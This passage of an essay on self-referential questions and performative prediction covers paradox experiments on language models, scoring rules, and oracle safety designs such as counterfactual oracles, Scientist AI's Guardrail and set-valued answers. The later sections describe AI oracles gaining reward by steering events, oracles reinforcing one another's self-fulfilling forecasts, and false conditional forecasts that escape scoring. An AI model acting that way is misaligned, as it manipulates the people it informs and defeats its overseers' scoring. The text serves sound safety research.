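| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 16% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 64% | 98% |

The gap in false verdicts averaged 31 points but varied widely between models, and for Llama-3.2-11B it was small enough to be due to chance. The average gap was about as large with registers as with statements, so the word "true" did not cause it.

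Difficulty alone doesn't explain the false verdicts of inconsistency on the circular systems. Bae tested this with *constraint twins*, which state the same logical conditions as a list of requirements on bits, without any statements about one another. The models got only 18% of the twins right, compared with 32% of the circular systems, but they called the twins inconsistent 36.4 percentage points less often.

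If a system judged contradictions as these models do and refused whenever it saw one, it would refuse many questions that have a good answer. Bae's full set of 144 circular systems also included some with several consistent assignments and 36 with none. The models called 64% of the inconsistent systems inconsistent, but also 43% of the others. Only about a third of their verdicts of inconsistency were right, even though a quarter of the systems were inconsistent. If only one in a hundred were inconsistent, the same error rates would make fewer than 2% of such verdicts right. The rarer genuine paradoxes are, the better a system has to be at recognising them if most of its refusals are to be correct.

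A model can recognise the textbook examples and still misjudge other self-referential sentences. In a smaller test with everyday wording, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly labelled every liar sentence inconsistent and every truth-teller sentence underdetermined, but it mislabelled all eight sentences of the form "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." Such a sentence is false because it contradicts itself, and calling it false leads to no further contradiction.

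Bae also looked for signs of the problem inside the models, using unrelated arithmetic statements to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. By the end of the question, this measure gave some indication of the right answer for the grounded twins, but did no better than chance for the circular systems. It might one day help to warn that a question is circular and unsettled, but it can't yet serve as a detector. It also did little better than chance on the constraint twins, so the poor result may not be specific to circular questions.

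The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. All four of Bae's models are small or old by comparison, and the prompt asked them to reason briefly. Qwen3-VL-8B, the smallest of the four, reasoned at length anyway and was by far the most accurate. A model that can write and run code could quickly test all 64 assignments. Bae warns that closed models and models specialised for reasoning may behave differently. About a third of the verdicts also changed when Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, although the gap between circular systems and twins remained.

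### Whether models hold back on ordinary questions

The evidence is much better on whether leading models decline to answer when they don't know an ordinary fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks factual questions and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. It has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate", more literally a guess rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined or answered only in part.

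In the autumn of 2026 the two lowest guess rates were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 11%, for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

Knowing more does not make a model guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly two-thirds of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. It got only about 59% of the questions right, but by the same arithmetic it got only about 5% wrong.

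Models have improved since Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in November 2025, when all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The leading models of late 2026 give far more right answers than wrong ones, even though the benchmark's new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

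Some frontier models now refuse quite readily, which removes one obstacle to refusing liar questions. But the benchmark tests whether a model detects that it lacks a fact about the world. The system filling in the spreadsheet may have every relevant fact and still answer wrongly, because it has not detected that row 40 will hold its own answer.

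## Predictions that defeat themselves

A forecast can have the same problem as the question in row 40 without mentioning itself. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and the traffic gets heavier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give this as an example of a self-negating prediction. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts, which here means changing the event's probability.

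In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that such effects necessarily invalidate economic forecasts. He reasoned that a forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that influenced the outcome it predicted. Forecasts of natural events didn't have this problem, since a weather report doesn't affect the storm it predicts.

The argument shows that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, but not that the outcome must then differ from the forecast. A forecaster who knew how people would react could publish a number that would be correct after they reacted, if such a number exists.

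### Why a gradual reaction leaves a correct forecast

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, proved that if the reaction to a published forecast is continuous, there is at least one number that can be published and still turn out to be correct. "Continuous" means that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

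So far, the reaction function f has mapped a yes-or-no answer to the resulting truth value. Now let the answer be a number p between 0 and 1, and let f(p) be the probability of the event after the answerer announces p. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p, so a self-consistent answer is again a fixed point of f.

The proof looks at the difference f(p) − p.

- At p = 0 the difference is f(0), which can't be negative because it is a probability.
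- At p = 1 the difference is f(1) − 1, which can't be positive.
- If f is continuous, so is the difference, and it can't get from one side of zero to the other without being zero somewhere.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a drawing exercise. A line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the square's diagonal. Every point on the diagonal represents a forecast that comes true, so at least one such forecast exists. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from a deeper result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

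Suppose that announcing a probability p of a traffic jam on a bridge makes the actual probability 0.8 − 0.6p, because some drivers heed the warning.

| Announced probability | Probability of a jam afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 (a flat "no") | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1 (a flat "yes") | 0.2 |

A flat "yes" is right only one time in five, and so is a flat "no". But p = 0.8 − 0.6p has the solution p = 0.5, and on days when the service announces 50%, there is a jam half the time. The Brier score also favours this answer. The average penalty for announcing p works out at 2.2p² − 2.2p + 0.8, which is 0.8 for either flat answer and reaches its minimum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. (With other numbers, the announcement with the lowest penalty need not be the self-consistent one.)

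If answers can be probabilities, the liar question's reaction function, f(a) = 1 − a, has a fixed point at 0.5. So Morgenstern was wrong to think that a public forecast can't be correct merely because it influences the outcome. An AI system that can answer in probabilities often has a correct answer when yes and no would both score badly.

### Finding the number

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of *private* prediction, which nobody hears about and which therefore changes nothing. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this assumes a lot, because to calculate the self-consistent forecast, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. The correct number is different for each level of belief, so it may exist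 without any forecaster ever finding it.

A forecaster could use trial and error instead, each day publishing the probability that resulted from the previous announcement. In the bridge example, a first announcement of 0.8 leads to 0.32, then 0.61, then 0.44, then 0.54. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the announcements approach 0.5. With the liar question's function, the same method alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. The method works here only if the reaction is smaller than the change in the forecast that causes it.

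Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a better method, proving that a learning algorithm can find forecasts that match outcomes on average without knowing the reaction function in advance or assuming that it is continuous. The algorithm publishes forecasts, observes what happens and adjusts, and its final forecasts may be partly random. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This largely answers Palacio-Vera's objection for a service that forecasts traffic every day. It helps much less with a single election or financial crisis, because the proof assumes many rounds with the same reaction function.

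In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a more elaborate model of an economy, with many markets and uncertainty. The paper shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

### When no number is correct

The simplest case with no solution is one in which the reaction to the prediction changes abruptly. Suppose the road authority bans lorries from the bridge whenever the announced probability of a jam is 0.5 or more, and that a jam is certain without the ban and impossible with it. A jam then happens exactly when the announced probability is below 0.5.

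- If the service announces any number below 0.5, there will be a jam, so the correct number would have been 1.
- If it announces 0.5 or more, there will be no jam, so the correct number would have been 0.

No number the service announces is correct, because the authority treats 0.5 or higher as a "yes" and anything lower as a "no", which turns the forecast back into a liar question. The service's smallest possible error is 0.5, which it gets by announcing 0.5.

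The service still influences what happens when it refuses to announce a number, because the authority has to do something on days without a forecast. If the authority leaves the bridge open to lorries, they cause a jam that the service could foresee but didn't announce. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) includes this effect in its mathematical treatment of AI oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. Its reaction function also has a value for the empty answer, which one can read as a refusal.

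A little noise in the authority's reaction brings a solution back. Suppose the official who decides on the ban misreads the announced figure by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −0.05 to +0.05. Below 0.45 the official never imposes the ban, and above 0.55 always does. In between, the probability of a jam falls steadily from 1 to 0:

f(p) = (0.55 − p)/0.1.

Setting this equal to p gives p = 0.5. An announcement of 0.5 leads to a ban half the time, and so to a jam half the time.

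The noise has to affect the decision. If the official reads the figure perfectly but the ban fails one time in ten, the probability of a jam drops from 1 to 0.1 at the threshold, so there is still no correct number.

The restored solution is also fragile. Announcing 0.51 instead of 0.5 lowers the probability of a jam to 0.4, so a forecast one percentage point away from the solution misses the resulting probability by eleven points. Correcting the forecast by trial and error increases the error. A forecaster that starts at 0.51 next announces 0.4, then 1, then 0, and then keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

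The correct forecast also carries little information about traffic, because it mostly reflects the authority's own rule. If the authority moved its threshold to 0.3 and the official misread the figure in the same way, the correct forecast would be about 0.32.

A jump removes the solution only if the probability drops from above the announced number to below it, and even then some announcement near the threshold is wrong by about half the drop or less. Perdomo gives an example in which announcing p makes the probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Every announcement is therefore wrong, but only by one percentage point. Choosing at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number removes even that error on average. The liar-like bridge is much worse because the authority's decision changes the probability from 1 to 0.

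### Whether real reactions jump

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the sociologist Richard Henshel concluded in 1995 that the theorem of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon rarely applies, because it assumes continuous reactions, which are at odds with how societies work.

According to Perdomo, school counsellors often decide which students should get extra attention by checking whether a student's predicted probability is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the prediction is the probability of graduating, the threshold is 0.7, and a student has a 0.6 chance of graduating without extra attention and a 0.8 chance with it. If the system predicts 0.6, the student gets the attention and the chance becomes 0.8. If it predicts 0.8, the student gets none and the chance is 0.6. No prediction is correct, and the best one, 0.7, is off by 0.1.

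A student whose chances are 0.3 without extra attention and 0.5 with it poses no such problem. A prediction of 0.5 is below the cut-off, so the student gets the attention and the prediction comes true. The difficulty affects only students whose two chances lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, and we can't infer how many such students there are from the existence of cut-offs. A system that reported both chances would also give the counsellor more useful information than any single number.

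A crowd can respond gradually to a forecast even if every person in it has a sharp threshold. One driver may avoid the bridge when the forecast reaches 40% and another when it reaches 45%, so traffic thins gradually as the forecast rises. Votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't respond to a forecast strictly continuously. But if voters switch one at a time, each jump is one vote high, and some forecast is within about half a vote of the result it would produce. Henshel's objection is therefore mathematically correct but often makes little difference in practice.

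A crowd may also react only weakly to a prediction. Polls can move voters towards the party that is behind (the underdog effect), which tends to make a forecast defeat itself, or towards the party that is ahead (the bandwagon effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings conflict on how strong the two effects are. If publishing a poll never moves the result by more than one percentage point, a forecaster who ignores the effect adds at most one point of error.

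Threshold reactions are most realistic where one official or one rule acts on the forecast. A program that acts whenever a published figure reaches a set level is closer to the bridge example than a human official is, because it adds no noise by misreading the figure. Even then, the forecast has a correct value unless the action is strong enough to move the probability back across the threshold.

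### A device that does the opposite

Since the 1960s, philosophers have discussed an extreme version of the threshold case called the *paradox of predictability*. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When given a prediction of which light it will flash, the box flashes the other one. A short computer program could do the same.

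The box may be completely deterministic. A predictor that knew its construction and everything else about the world should then be able to work out what it will do, yet any prediction it shows the box will be wrong. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the situation to two equations. P is the prediction, written as 0 or 1, and A is the box's later action. The predictor needs P = A, but the box ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, the same equation that the liar question produces.

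Michael Scriven argued in 1965 from a case of this kind that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers disagree, because the device need not be human and its action remains fully determined. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The device will then do 1. Anyone can work this out, including the predictor, but if the predictor wrote 1, the device would do 0.

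Rummens and Cuypers explain the failure by counting equations. The state of the world and the laws of nature fix both the prediction P and the device's action A, since writing down a prediction is a physical event. Requiring P to equal A adds a third condition on two quantities that are already fixed, and nothing guarantees that they will meet it. For an observer outside the universe, the prediction is a third quantity, which the observer can set equal to A. More knowledge or faster calculation therefore doesn't help a predictor inside the world if it has to show the device its prediction in time for the device to react.

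Sealing the prediction in an envelope until the device has acted helps, because what the device does then no longer depends on what the predictor wrote, and the predictor can write down the right answer. But a sealed prediction is safe only if the people or machines it concerns can't reconstruct it. Scriven's device never sees the prediction, but it has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so it calculates the prediction for itself and does the opposite. Anyone with a copy of an AI forecaster that always gives the same output for the same input could also reconstruct a sealed forecast by running the copy.

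Sealing a forecast is a good way to test the forecaster's skill, but a sealed traffic forecast can't help anyone choose a route. If the service publishes it while drivers can still react, the forecast may turn out false, because it described what would happen if nobody read it.

### Whether any of this concerns truth

One could accept all of this and still deny that it has much to do with semantic paradox. "There will be a jam on the bridge" is true or false in the ordinary way, and the trouble comes from what lorry drivers and road authorities do.

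Philosophers differ on how closely self-defeating predictions are related to the liar paradox. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox of predictability doesn't support the view that free will is compatible with determinism. In a review of that paper, Dzhafarov imagines an all-knowing demon that tries to predict whether it will move in an hour and can always do the opposite. As far as the prediction is concerned, Dzhafarov considers this just a variant of the liar paradox. Ismael is more cautious. Asking an oracle the liar question creates the same structure as the box with two lights, but with the box, the event comes after the prediction and the link between them is causal rather than logical.

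Ismael also considers the objection that the puzzle depends on semantic notions, since without an interpretation the prediction is only a signal entering a machine. Ismael replies that the whole process can be described without mentioning prediction: information sufficient to determine an event reaches a system built to prevent that event. This is a good defence of the puzzle as a question about physics. But in making it Ismael concedes most of the objection, because a puzzle that can be stated without the notion of prediction can hardly be a paradox about truth.

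The objection is therefore right about the kind of problem this is. But if the reaction function has no fixed point, there is no correct answer for a truth objective to reward, whether the cause is the wording of a question or a ban on lorries.

The difference matters more for the remedy, because people can change a causal link. The authority could base its ban on a count of vehicles instead of the forecast, or phase the ban in gradually as the forecast rises. Either change would make a correct forecast possible again. No similar change can fix "This sentence is false", because its meaning includes the claim that it is false.

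## Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast that influences its own outcome can also have several correct values instead of none. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an AI oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. The chance of success becomes 0.1 if the oracle announces 0.1, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 would also be correct, but it is unstable. If the oracle announces 0.79, the actual chance is slightly lower, and an oracle that kept correcting its forecast would eventually reach 0.1. Starting from 0.81, it would rise to 0.9.

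This is the truth-teller question again, with probabilities instead of yes and no. A truth objective that rewards every correct forecast equally doesn't favor any of the three numbers. But the choice matters to the founder, because forecasting one of them would probably end her company.

Lending can work the same way. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The effect in a stock market is less obvious. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) considers an oracle influential enough to move the market and asks how likely its predictions are to defeat themselves rather than come true.

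Betting on an event can change it as well. In October 2025 people were betting on which words executives of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would say during an earnings call. At the end of the call the chief executive mentioned the bets and listed several of the words, including "Bitcoin" and "Web3", to make sure someone had said them. But the chief executive was reacting to the existence of the bets, whatever the odds were, so the case is only a loose parallel to the startup.

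### A correct forecast can have a larger error

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguished two standards for judging performative predictions. A *performatively stable* prediction is the best one for the outcomes it brings about. For a single probability judged by the Brier score, stable means self-consistent. A *performatively optimal* prediction has the smallest average error when each prediction is judged by the outcomes it would itself bring about.

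These predictions are usually different. In a simple version of an example from the 2020 paper, announcing a probability p of heads makes a coin land heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p.

- Announcing 0.75 makes the probability of heads 0.75, so the forecast is self-consistent. The average Brier penalty is 0.1875.
- Announcing 0.83 makes the probability about 0.77. The forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points, but the average penalty is only 0.183, the lowest possible.

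To see why exaggeration pays, write f for the probability that results from announcing p. The average Brier penalty is then

(f − p)² + f(1 − f).

The term (f − p)² measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The term f(1 − f) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it shrinks as f approaches 0 or 1. Unlike a weather forecaster, a performative forecaster can reduce its penalty by making the event more predictable, even if the forecast becomes less accurate.

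Heitzig gives an explicit reaction function for the startup:

f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

It produces the following penalties.

| Announced chance of success | Chance afterwards | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An oracle that minimised this penalty would announce either certain failure or certain success. Both forecasts are wrong by five percentage points but score better than any correct forecast. Their scores are equal, so the oracle still has no reason to choose success over failure.

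People disagree about whether an oracle should be allowed to gain from steering events in this way. Perdomo proves that forecasts can exactly match the probabilities they bring about and still have an average error as large as that of any alternative. For example, suppose an event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 gives the correct probability, but turns the event into a coin toss and so receives the largest penalty a correct forecast can have. On this view, steering events can be a legitimate way to predict them better.

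That is reasonable if people want predictability. But the founder wants her company to succeed, and a predictable failure gets as good a Brier score as a predictable success.

### Whether a better scoring rule would help

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters who can't influence the event get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report scores worse on average. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Developers use the logarithmic score to train language models to predict text.

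Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that a self-consistent forecast scores best for every performative prediction. They prove that for any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but another forecast scores better. This can happen even when the outcome's probability always changes by less than the forecast does.

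They also prove that such conflicts are normal. If we draw a smooth reaction function at random, then under mild conditions the best-scoring announcement is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at 0 or 1. With the Brier score this is easy to check. If a forecaster at a self-consistent p raises the announcement slightly, the average penalty changes at the rate

f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. This is zero only if the reaction is flat at that point or p is exactly one half. The first bridge example had its self-consistent forecast at one half, which is why the Brier score favoured the correct answer there.

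By the same calculation, the forecast of a yes-or-no event that scores best under the Brier score is wrong by at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. Weak influence can therefore cause only a small error. If moving a forecast by ten percentage points moves the probability by only one, the error can't exceed five points. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, and the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. That is a substantial error, but we can learn little from random reaction functions about how strongly real people react.

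For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had also constructed rules that remove the incentive to manipulate events, in a narrower model that includes audits. But high accuracy makes the penalties for misreporting extremely uneven. With a slope of up to 1 and a permitted error of about one percentage point, the rule in Oesterheld and colleagues' proof penalises a small misreport near 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2. A system trained on it would learn very little about forecasting near 1/2. They prove that every proper rule this accurate has a similar defect. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

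Even a rule that makes forecasts nearly correct can favour one correct forecast over another. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. A proper scoring rule gives its best score to one of the two extremes. The rule from their proof favours the extreme that gives the higher probability to whichever outcome the designer happened to list first. If that outcome is the bank run, the AI gets its best score by announcing 0.9, which makes a run very likely.

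Another approach is to score only the error (f − p)² and leave out how predictable the event is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that an unbiased estimate of such an error gives forecasters a reason to be correct. One way to estimate it is to observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, after the same forecast, since the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) equals (f − p)² on average. A traffic service can do this by comparing similar days, but a founder can't launch the same startup twice. Scoring only the error also gives the founder no reason to prefer any of the three correct forecasts over the others, because each has an error of zero.

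Designers can also change how the system learns. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the trial-and-error method from the bridge example, which doesn't reward the system for choosing a particular self-consistent forecast. But the result then depends on the system's first forecast. In the startup example, a system that starts with a forecast of 0.4 ends at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.85 ends at 0.9.

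### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

An oracle can't steer events through an answer that nobody reads. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) therefore propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it.

A counterfactual oracle writes down a forecast, which a separate mechanism occasionally erases before anyone sees it. The designers later compare the erased forecast with what happened, and they score the oracle only in these cases. A forecast that people read earns no score, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. In the startup example, Heitzig sets the chance of success without an answer at 0.4, so a counterfactual oracle would announce 0.4.

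Heitzig objects that this answer rests on the false assumption that the founder never learns it. She asked the question intending to read the reply. If she and her investors read 0.4 and take it as a forecast, the chance of success falls to about 0.31.

The objection is right about the founder's question, but for warnings the unread answer is often the useful one. Someone who asks about the risk of a traffic jam or an epidemic usually wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about potential risks, where we want predictions that defeat themselves. A warning can be useful even if it doesn't come true, as long as readers know it describes what would happen if nobody acted.

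Erasure has practical limits too. Each real erasure leaves someone without a forecast, although *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that erases forecasts only in the system's planning model. If several oracles forecast the same event and their answers are erased at different times, one oracle's "unread" forecast is still scored in a world that the other oracles' forecasts have influenced. The oracles could then learn to repeat one another's self-fulfilling predictions.

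Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can transmit only a little information. This makes elaborate manipulation harder, but an oracle that could output only "0.1" or "0.9" would still have to make the choice that worries the founder.

A *conditional forecast* avoids some of these problems by giving a separate probability for each way people might respond. For the bridge, the service could announce that a jam is certain without a lorry ban and impossible with one. Both statements stay true whatever the authority does. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if the forecast affects the event only through the responses it lists. Without further assumptions about how the forecast works, this condition is also necessary for the guarantee. The founder's oracle could give one probability for each level of investment, but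 it would also have to account for the forecast's effect on her own morale.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because people see the outcome of only the choice that is made. Suppose the startup will certainly fail without funding but could succeed with it, and the oracle announces that it will certainly fail either way. The investors stay away and the startup fails. The oracle gets a perfect score for its forecast without funding, and nobody finds out that its other forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues show that tying the score to how well the decision turns out for the person making it can, in some cases, remove the incentive to give such false forecasts.

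### Leaving the choice to code that people can inspect

*Scientist AI* is a design for an AI system that predicts events without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. A *Predictor* estimates probabilities from a fixed set of data, and a *Scaffold*, code outside the Predictor, selects which estimates to release.

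Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after the system releases an answer. The developers may include those events in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor therefore gets no reward for making the world more predictable, the incentive that causes trouble under ordinary scoring.

The design also removes the circularity from the Predictor's task. The Predictor only has to answer questions such as "How likely is success if the system announces 0.3?", each of which has an ordinary answer. Statisticians call the hypothetical announcement an *intervention* because it is set from outside, regardless of why the system might have chosen that number. The Predictor's answers supply the reaction function f, and the Scaffold looks for a number q with f(q) = q.

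If there is no such number, the Scaffold can release one that comes as close as possible, such as 0.5 for the bridge with the sudden ban. If there are several, it must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest criteria such as how well the forecast satisfies f(q) = q, how well the system has matched the data in the past, and how low the forecast's predicted probability of harm is.

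The Scaffold can also withhold the forecast. A *Guardrail* first compares the predicted risk of a specified harm if the forecast is released with the risk if nothing is released. It measures both risks in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and blocks the forecast if the increase reaches a set threshold. Suppose the harm is a bank run, its probability is 0.2 if the newspaper publishes no forecast, and the threshold is 0.5.

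| Forecast of a bank run | Change in log-odds compared with no forecast | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | release |
| 0.6 | +1.8 | withhold |
| 0.9 | +3.6 | withhold |

The newspaper would publish 0.1, which would come true and also make a run less likely. This is better than using a scoring rule to choose the number.

It works well because almost everyone wants to avoid a bank run. The startup case is harder. If the harm to avoid is the company's failure, the Scaffold should announce 0.9. If the harm is investors losing their money, 0.1 might be safer, since it keeps them from investing. Auditing can show which criterion the designers chose, but someone still has to choose it. Heitzig aims to avoid this kind of judgement.

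Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assume in their comparison that releasing nothing is the cautious option, and they say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Many forecasts that each add an acceptable amount of risk could together add an unacceptable amount. Their paper sets out requirements and a safety argument but doesn't test a finished system.

### Answering with a range

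Heitzig proposes that the oracle announce a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it nothing to decide. Requiring only that the resulting probability lie in the set would still leave the oracle a choice, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet that requirement. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information.

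Readers may narrow a range down. An investor told "between 0.1 and 0.4" might settle on 0.2 and act on that. Heitzig's stricter condition therefore requires the announced set C to consist of exactly the probabilities that could result when people act on some subset of C, including the empty set, or refusal. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition.

We can find this set by starting from the empty answer and repeatedly adding the consequences of what it already contains. The calculation is simplest if we allow only intervals (unbroken ranges). For the startup, the chance after a refusal is 0.4, and the formula above gives the rest.

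| Step | Result added | Range so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | empty |
| 1 | A refusal leads to 0.4 | 0.4 only |
| 2 | Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.4 |
| 3 | Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.4 |
| 4 | Announcing 0.23 leads to 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.4 |
| 5 | Announcing 0.17 leads to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.4 |
| Limit | Announcing 0.1 leads to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The oracle announces "between 0.1 and 0.4". If people settle on any number in that range, the resulting chance is between 0.1 and 0.31, so the answer remains true. If they ignore the answer and behave as they would after a refusal, the chance is 0.4, which is also in the range.

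Heitzig proves that, under three assumptions, the answer always runs from the result of a refusal to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach starting from that result.

- The reaction to a single number is continuous.
- A higher number never leads to a lower probability.
- A range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it.

The last assumption could easily fail, because people may react to vagueness itself. In Heitzig's worked example, ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chances back towards 0.4. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set then consists of a continuous range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and isolated points above it, which a founder would probably find of little use.

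A smallest set exists even without these assumptions, because enlarging a set never removes any of the reactions it allows. The rule therefore gives an answer even when no single number is correct. In the example of the bridge with the sudden lorry ban, a refusal leads to a jam, so 1 goes into the set. Announcing 1 leads to a ban and no jam, so 0 goes in too. If the authority responds to every announcement by either definitely imposing the ban or definitely not imposing it, no other number goes in, and the answer is "0 or 1". That answer is correct, but anyone who knew that the authority would act decisively could have given it without an oracle.

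For the startup, the range leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig defends this by arguing that someone who starts without information and keeps asking would never reach them. But the founder would surely want to know that a confident forecast could come true. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-consistent number, which gives "between 0.1 and 0.9". This version treats success and failure even-handedly but is much less informative. Somebody has to choose between the two versions, but they can do so once, before the system is asked any questions.

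A more serious worry is that a tiny difference in the starting point can change the answer. If the chance of success after a refusal were 0.79, the rule would give "between 0.1 and 0.79", but at 0.81 it would give "between 0.81 and 0.9". An oracle that can't choose its answer could still change the result by slightly misestimating that chance.

Heitzig's safeguard is to train the network that estimates reactions only for accuracy, and to have a separate search apply the rule. This removes the reward for distorting an estimate, but the estimates may still be inaccurate. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because people observe what happens only after the answer the oracle actually gives. The rule could serve as one of the criteria in the Scientist AI design, but that design releases a single forecast and would have to release a range instead.

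### What happens when the system says nothing

The counterfactual oracle, the Guardrail and the smallest range all rely on an estimate of what happens when people get no forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports that estimate as its answer, the Guardrail compares other forecasts with it, and the calculation of the range starts from it.

The effect of a refusal depends on why the system refused. Suppose savers know that the newspaper withholds its forecast whenever publishing it would make a bank run much more likely. If the forecast is missing one morning, they can treat the silence as a warning, just as the user in the merger example learned a secret from the assistant's refusal. The probability of a run after silence might then be 0.7 instead of 0.2, and publishing 0.6 would have been safer than publishing nothing. But if the newspaper starts publishing such forecasts, silence stops being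 a warning and its effect changes again. The Guardrail's decision therefore depends on the effect of silence, which itself depends on how the Guardrail decides.

Random erasures avoid this loop. If a coin toss decides when the newspaper publishes nothing, and savers know it, they can't infer anything about the bank from a missing forecast. Erasures also make it possible to observe what happens without a forecast, which the other methods have to estimate. A newspaper could go without a bank forecast on a few days a year to learn this. The founder, however, asks only once, so an erasure would leave her with no answer.

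## Systems that judge their own answers

An answer can change the facts through the mark it receives, even if nobody acts on the answer. An example is the answer to "Will your answer to this question be marked correct?" The grader creates the relevant fact by giving the mark, whereas the fact needed to mark an answer about yesterday's weather already exists.

| Answer | If the grader marks it correct | If the grader marks it incorrect |
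|---|---|---|
| Yes | The answer is true, so the mark is right | The answer is false, so the mark is right |
| No | The answer is false, so the mark is wrong | The answer is true, so the mark is wrong |

The mark m is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". An accurate mark for "yes" must satisfy m = m. Both marks do, so the grader faces a truth-teller problem. An accurate mark for "no" must satisfy m = 1 − m. Neither mark does, so the grader faces a liar problem. No grader can be perfect on this question because "no" cannot be marked accurately, whereas the original liar question could have a perfect grader but the answerer could not answer it correctly.

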